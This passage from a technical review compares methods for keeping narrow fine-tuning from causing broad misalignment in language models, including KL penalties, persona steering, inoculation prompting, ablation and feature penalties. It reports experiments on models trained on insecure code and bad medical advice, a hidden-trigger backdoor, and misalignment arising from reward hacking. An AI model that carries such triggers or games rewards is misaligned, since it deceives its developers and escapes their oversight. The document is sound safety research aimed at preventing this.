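The removal affects what the model can learn as well as what it computes. The first number is always zero after the removal, so changing its original value can't affect the loss. If the gradient with respect to the activations would have been $(5, 1)$, the part that reaches earlier layers is $(0, 1)$. Training therefore doesn't directly strengthen the concept, and has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the developer stops removing the directions, and the model can use the concept again where appropriate.

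Nadaf's experiment with a persona subspace shows that blocking directions during training can prevent misalignment. But the narrow behaviour disappeared too, perhaps because the model had no other easy way to produce it. In the medical example, blocking directions would be useful only if the model could learn to give bad medical advice without the evil persona.

The developer may also have to choose new directions for each dataset, since the misalignment direction that Li and colleagues found for insecure code did not work for bad medical advice. They ablated the direction after training, though, so ablating it during training might have a different effect.

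### The same aim without a constraint

Preventive steering, inoculation prompting and concept ablation minimise the ordinary task loss under altered conditions. They do not solve the constrained problem, because they have no alignment loss or tolerance, and training includes no check on how the model behaves once conditions return to normal.

Steering, inoculation and ablation serve the same aim as a constraint because they act on the reason narrow training has broad effects. A broad trait such as malice helps the model fit the narrow data, so training strengthens it. A constraint forbids the model from learning the trait even though it fits the data. Steering and inoculation supply the trait from outside during training, so learning it no longer lowers the loss much, and ablation prevents the trait from lowering the loss at all.

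A developer can still apply the alignment limit after training. They could train several models with different steering strengths or instructions, measure each model's alignment under normal conditions, and, from those within the tolerance, choose the one that performs best on the task. This is a crude search for a solution to the constrained problem, and it needs test prompts that cover the contexts the developer wants to protect.

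### When nobody foresaw the side effect

A judge requires the least foresight about how the model will misbehave. A developer can ask it to look for anything harmful or dishonest, and it may flag a problem that nobody had described. But it can only score answers the model gives during training, and the side effect may not appear in them.

Inoculation requires a description of the trait, and describing a neighbouring trait instead may not work. Wichers and colleagues also tried instructions to praise the user in the divisor example. The trained model praised users less, but most of these instructions left it as sycophantic as before or made it more so. A developer who noticed the flattering tone of the training data but missed the habit of agreeing would have inoculated against the wrong trait.

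A broad description can work even on data it doesn't fit. The "malicious, evil" instruction worked on the data about unpopular tastes, which contains nothing malicious. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that appeared only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. An instruction to be evil whenever the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely stopped the trigger from causing broad misalignment, even though it didn't identify the token. The plain "malicious, evil" instruction was much less effective, so the developer still had to suspect that there was a hidden trigger.

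Building a persona vector also requires a description of the trait, and the vector may affect more than that trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* suggests that persona vectors partly overlap with the directions that control refusals. In its tests, steering mostly made the models safer, but not for sycophancy in a Llama model. A developer would have to test for side effects of the steering as well as of the training data.

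Ablation acts only on side effects whose directions the developer has chosen. To find these directions, the developer can first fine-tune a copy of the model without protection, look for the directions that changed most, as Wang and colleagues did with a sparse autoencoder, and decide which to remove in the real run. But the developer still has to recognise that a direction is unwanted. In the divisor example, a direction that represents agreeing with the user might look harmless, because the user in the training data is always right.

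## Which methods do best when they are compared directly?

Azarbal and colleagues and Kaczér and colleagues each compared several of these methods on the same data. Both teams trained models to give bad advice in one field, so a good method had to preserve that narrow behaviour while preventing it from spreading. Their results differ most on the KL penalty, which was among the best methods in Azarbal and colleagues' benchmark but prevented too much learning in Kaczér and colleagues'. This is probably mainly because the teams computed the penalty on different prompts.

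### Seven methods with little alignment data

Azarbal and colleagues used the two running examples, with about 300 general alignment examples for the medical one and corrections about capital cities for the divisor one. They compared seven methods:

- mixing the alignment examples into the task data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on the alignment prompts
- matching hidden activations on the alignment prompts
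- preference optimisation
- gradient projection
- Safe LoRA
- O-LoRA, which trains one LoRA addition on the task and another on the alignment data, and keeps them in perpendicular subspaces to reduce interference.

Each point on the plots is a trained model. In the medical plot, the height is the share of medical answers that the judge marked as misaligned, which here means success at the task. The horizontal position is the share of aligned answers to Betley and colleagues' broad questions. Training with several penalty weights gives a curve for each method, and the ideal model would be in the top right corner. A limit on side effects is a vertical line, and the best method under that limit has the highest point to the right of the line.

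No method reached the ideal corner of the trade-off plot in the medical example. The KL penalty and preference optimisation came closest. Preference optimisation needs two answers per prompt, but the comparison controlled for the total number of samples, so its result doesn't come from having more data. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods plotted, and O-LoRA did so badly that it was left out. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the trade-off, and results varied little between runs.

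In the divisor example, the KL penalty and activation matching both looked promising, but gradient projection did best. It appears as a single point because it has no obvious strength to vary. The 95% confidence intervals from six training runs were wide, even for plain training on the task data, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. Safe LoRA did poorly again. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the difference between the aligned and the base model represents refusals but not resistance to sycophancy, and that post-training may even increase sycophancy.

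They conclude that a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods. This fits the medical results, except for preference optimisation, but in the divisors example gradient projection did at least as well as the KL penalty. The reason to favour the KL penalty is that it did well in both examples.

### Safeguards for a fine-tuning service

Kaczér and colleagues looked for a safeguard that a company could apply to its customers' training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B for one pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice. They tested a KL penalty and a penalty on changes in activations (LDIFS), both computed on this task data. They also tried persona steering, inoculation prompting and adding general examples chosen either at random or by the gap in loss between aligned and misaligned models.

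They tried several strengths of each method on the smaller model, then chose one per method and used it on all four datasets and both models. They measured side effects with Betley and colleagues' eight questions, each in three formats, and the narrow behaviour with 30 unseen questions from the training field. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, using the same thresholds for misalignment and coherence as the original work.

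The table gives the percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. The added examples amounted to 5% of the task data.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Incoherent, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.75 | 51.73 | 32.07 |
| KL penalty on task data | 1.58 | 35.77 | 3.54 |
| Activation penalty on task data | 20.21 | 51.27 | 32.07 |
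| Persona steering | 0.17 | 29.67 | 2.83 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75 | 52.47 | 17.03 |
| Random examples added | 4.42 | 52.00 | 31.03 |
| Selected examples added, refusals removed | 1.48 | 52.35 | 31.74 |

The KL penalty and the selected examples reduced general misalignment about equally, by more than 90%. But the KL penalty also cut bad medical advice, the intended narrow behaviour, by almost a third, while the selected examples left it unchanged. Persona steering reduced side effects the most, but also did the most damage to the narrow behaviour.

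The loss of narrow behaviour may be larger than these figures show, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among the coherent medical answers, 76% were misaligned without a safeguard and 77% with selected examples, compared with 37% for the KL penalty and 31% for persona steering. The incoherent answers may also be bad advice that the judge rated incoherent because it was so absurd. After training on bad answers, 32% of legal answers and 44% of security answers were incoherent, compared with fewer than 1% in each field after training on good ones.

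On the larger model, persona steering reduced general misalignment from 35.42% to 0.38%, but it also almost eliminated the narrow behaviour, cutting bad medical advice from 64.33% to 3.20%. The selected examples preserved the bad medical advice (59.20%) but left 7.89% of general answers misaligned. Raising the added data from 5% to 50% cut general misalignment to 0.42% with no loss of the narrow behaviour, but required 50% more training.

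Inoculation prompting worked better on the larger model. Across the four datasets, it reduced the average rate of general misalignment from 18.8% to 11.5% in the smaller model and from 30.3% to 4.5% in the larger one.

### How the ranking depends on the chosen strength

A comparison at one strength per method can be misleading, since a different strength could give a better balance. Kaczér and colleagues also published their results at other strengths. These are for the 7-billion-parameter model and the medical data:

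| Method | Strength | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | λ = 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| KL penalty | λ = 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| KL penalty | λ = 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Persona steering | α = 1 | 2.50 | 52.57 |
| Persona steering | α = 1.5 | 1.46 | 49.53 |
| Persona steering | α = 5 | 0.17 | 29.67 |
| Selected examples | 1% added | 11.79 | 51.00 |
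| Selected examples | 5% added | 1.48 | 52.35 |
| Selected examples | 50% added | 0.08 | 51.10 |

If the developer accepts at most 2% misaligned answers to general questions, persona steering at a strength of 1.5 meets the limit and keeps nearly all of the narrow behaviour, so it almost matches the selected examples. It looks much worse in the main comparison, where the team used a strength of 5 because weaker steering reduced misalignment less and could make answers much less coherent. On insecure code, for example, a strength of 1 left 55% of general answers incoherent.

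The selected examples have a clearer advantage on the legal data. Even at a strength of 1, persona steering cut bad legal advice, the behaviour being trained, from 22.73% to 13.67% and left 9.46% of general answers misaligned. With 5% selected examples, the rate of bad legal advice was 21.73%, and 0.79% of general answers were misaligned.

The KL penalty would also have worked better with a different weight for each dataset. On the insecure code dataset, a weight of 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54% and barely changed the rate of insecure code (50.23%, compared with 51.60% without a safeguard). The weight of 0.1 used in the main comparison halved that rate to 25.69%. No single weight suited both code and medicine, which is a practical reason to set a tolerance and adjust the multiplier during training. Neither benchmark included a method that does this.

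### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

Most customers of a fine-tuning service aren't training models to give bad advice, so Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards interfered with ordinary learning. They created an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning, so that in one version "+" means multiplication and "×" means addition. The original model solved none of these problems, and ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 30%. With the KL penalty the score stayed at zero, while with every other safeguard it reached at least 28%. The two harder versions showed the same pattern. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48% with the KL penalty and 37% with ordinary fine-tuning.

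This task is extreme. Answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, is more realistic. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning brought it to 41.6% and fine-tuning with the KL penalty to 44.6%. Persona steering did better still, averaging 48.9% over five runs, compared with 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the steering may prevent overfitting, but they don't know whether this would happen with other models or data.

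Persona steering failed in a reinforcement learning experiment that trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about school mathematics problems before answering. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no safeguard | 90.7% |
| With persona steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| With persona steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
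| With KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 1.0 | 61.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With random general examples, 5% | 91.3% |

In supervised fine-tuning, a steered model still trains on correct answers because the training data supplies them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself while the evil vector distorts its activations. If few of those answers are right, there is little to reinforce, which probably explains the collapse. The KL penalty did limited damage at low strength, but at high strength the model ended up worse than before training.

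The experiment measured learning on harmless problems. It doesn't show which safeguards would prevent misalignment that arises from reinforcement learning.

### Why the KL penalty ranks differently

Azarbal and colleagues computed the KL penalty on alignment prompts, and Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the task data. A result in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) helps to explain why this matters. Let $h$ be a judge's score between 0 and 1 for an answer, and let $\kappa$ be the average KL divergence between the new and the reference model's answers on some set of prompts. Then

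$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}[h]\,\bigr| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.02$, the average score on those prompts can change by at most 0.1. The guarantee holds only for the prompts and context where the developer measured the divergence, so a bound from the training context doesn't apply to plain chat.

The formula also gives a lower bound on the divergence when the change in behaviour is known. Fine-tuning without a safeguard raised the share of bad medical answers from 0.23% to 51.73%, an increase of 51.5 percentage points, so the divergence on medical prompts must be at least $2 \times 0.515^2 = 0.53$. A KL penalty on the task data penalises this change, but a KL penalty on non-medical prompts need not. The calculation is only a guide, because it applies to whole answers written by the model, while Kaczér and colleagues compared probabilities on the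 training answers.

In the first benchmark, the alignment answers were of uneven quality and mixing worked badly, which may also have made the KL penalty look better by comparison.

The teams also used different thresholds for misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment, and Kaczér and colleagues if it scored below 30. An answer that scored 60 would count as misaligned only in Azarbal and colleagues' benchmark. A method that prevents extreme answers but allows mildly bad ones would therefore do better in Kaczér and colleagues' benchmark.

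No published experiment appears to compare the two KL penalties on the same model and data. Such an experiment would take fairly little compute. It could reuse the medical data and one diverse set of alignment prompts, train with each penalty at several strengths, and compare both with mixing the same prompts and their answers into the training data. Until someone runs it, the claim that the choice of prompts explains most of the disagreement rests on theory and on a comparison between benchmarks that differ in other ways.

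### Later comparisons

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared the KL penalty, persona steering during training, steering after training and inoculation prompting with a method of their own. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on bad financial advice. They then selected 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$, $K^+$ the features that misalignment strengthens and $K^-$ those it weakens. Their training loss is

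$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max\bigl(0,\, z_k^{\theta} - z_k^{\theta_0}\bigr)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max\bigl(0,\, z_k^{\theta_0} - z_k^{\theta}\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the average is over the answers in the task data. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction, and it leaves all other changes free.

Penalising the 20 features found with financial advice cut misalignment by 93% on average across six fields. The narrow behaviour fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features had no such effect. This suggests that the activation penalty of Kaczér and colleagues failed because it spread a weak constraint over everything, not because it measured activations on the task data.

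Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the strength of every method, which is fairer than using one fixed strength, and averaged the results over the six fields. Their method had the best trade-off, but they designed both the method and the comparison, and no other team has confirmed the ranking yet. Their KL penalty follows the one Kaczér and colleagues used, so it probably has the same disadvantage.

After several passes through the data, misalignment returned even with a heavy penalty on the 20 features, apparently because the model found other features that served the same purpose. But Azarbal and colleagues found that longer training improved the trade-off when they used a KL penalty on alignment prompts. This may be because their penalty applies to the answers themselves, while penalising 20 features leaves the model many other ways to produce the same bad answers. The experiments differ in too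 many ways to be sure.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting weakened the trained behaviour as well as the misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on insecure code, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, but it also reduced insecure code from 27.8% to 9.7% of coherent code. Kaczér and colleagues saw almost no such loss in their 32-billion-parameter model, where insecure code fell from 56.67% to 54.70%. The two studies may have used different instructions or tests for insecure code.

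In the same paper, training that avoided the persona direction reduced misaligned answers to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when the training avoided a random direction, and the model still wrote insecure code. This is more encouraging than Nadaf's experiment, in which blocking the persona directions also removed the narrow behaviour.

### How much weight the rankings can bear

Small differences in the main tables of Kaczér and colleagues mean little, because each score comes from a single training run, except in the Faroese and reinforcement learning experiments, which have repeated runs. For the same KL penalty on legal data, they report general misalignment of 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another, a difference as large as many of the gaps between the leading methods. The paper also gives two sizes for the reinforcement learning test set, 100 problems and 1,319.

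Language models judged the answers in all these comparisons. Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of their judging with the larger GPT-4o and got the same ranking but different absolute scores. A result such as "1.5% misaligned" is therefore more useful for comparing methods within one benchmark than as an estimate of risk.

The largest model in either benchmark had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained had. Model size can change how the methods rank, as it did for inoculation prompting. Neither benchmark included early stopping, which requires no extra training and worked well for insecure code in very large models, though not for medical advice.

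In both benchmarks, the researchers also knew which side effect to look for. Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who inspected their data could have predicted the problem, and that subtler flaws might be harder to handle. Kaczér and colleagues tested their selected examples in a new field of bad advice, but not against a new kind of side effect.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that adding selected examples is a form of data mixing, so it may also have left some misalignment that the usual questions don't reveal. They didn't test for this hidden misalignment with the selected examples, the KL penalty or persona steering, so a method's score may overstate how well it works. A benchmark could test for it by adding cues from the training data to the questions.

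Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison doesn't settle the ranking either, because they measured how well models kept refusing harmful requests, not whether a harmful narrow behaviour stayed narrow.

### What developers use

Dubiński and colleagues, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), say that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for production models. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the method reduced the misalignment that followed from reward hacking by 75–90%, and they recommended it for production training.

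Dubiński and colleagues write that KL penalties and preventive steering are "not commonly part of production post-training pipelines". They presumably mean KL penalties used to prevent emergent misalignment, since reinforcement learning from human feedback often includes a KL penalty for other reasons. The methods that led the two benchmarks may therefore not be the ones used in production.

Neither benchmark tests inoculation prompting as Anthropic used it, in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers, which usually include its reasoning. Kaczér and colleagues tested it against misalignment only in supervised fine-tuning on answers from other models. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by training DeepSeek-V3.1, with an inoculation prompt, on deliberately wrong trivia answers from another model. When they used the same prompt in testing, 18.4% of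 the answers to general questions were misaligned if the training data had contained only the answers. The rate was 3.1% if the data had also included the other model's reasoning, and 6.3% if they had removed the reasoning but kept the empty tags around it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary safety training. After a model had learned to reward-hack, reinforcement learning from human feedback removed its misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some measures in tests where the model acted as an agent.
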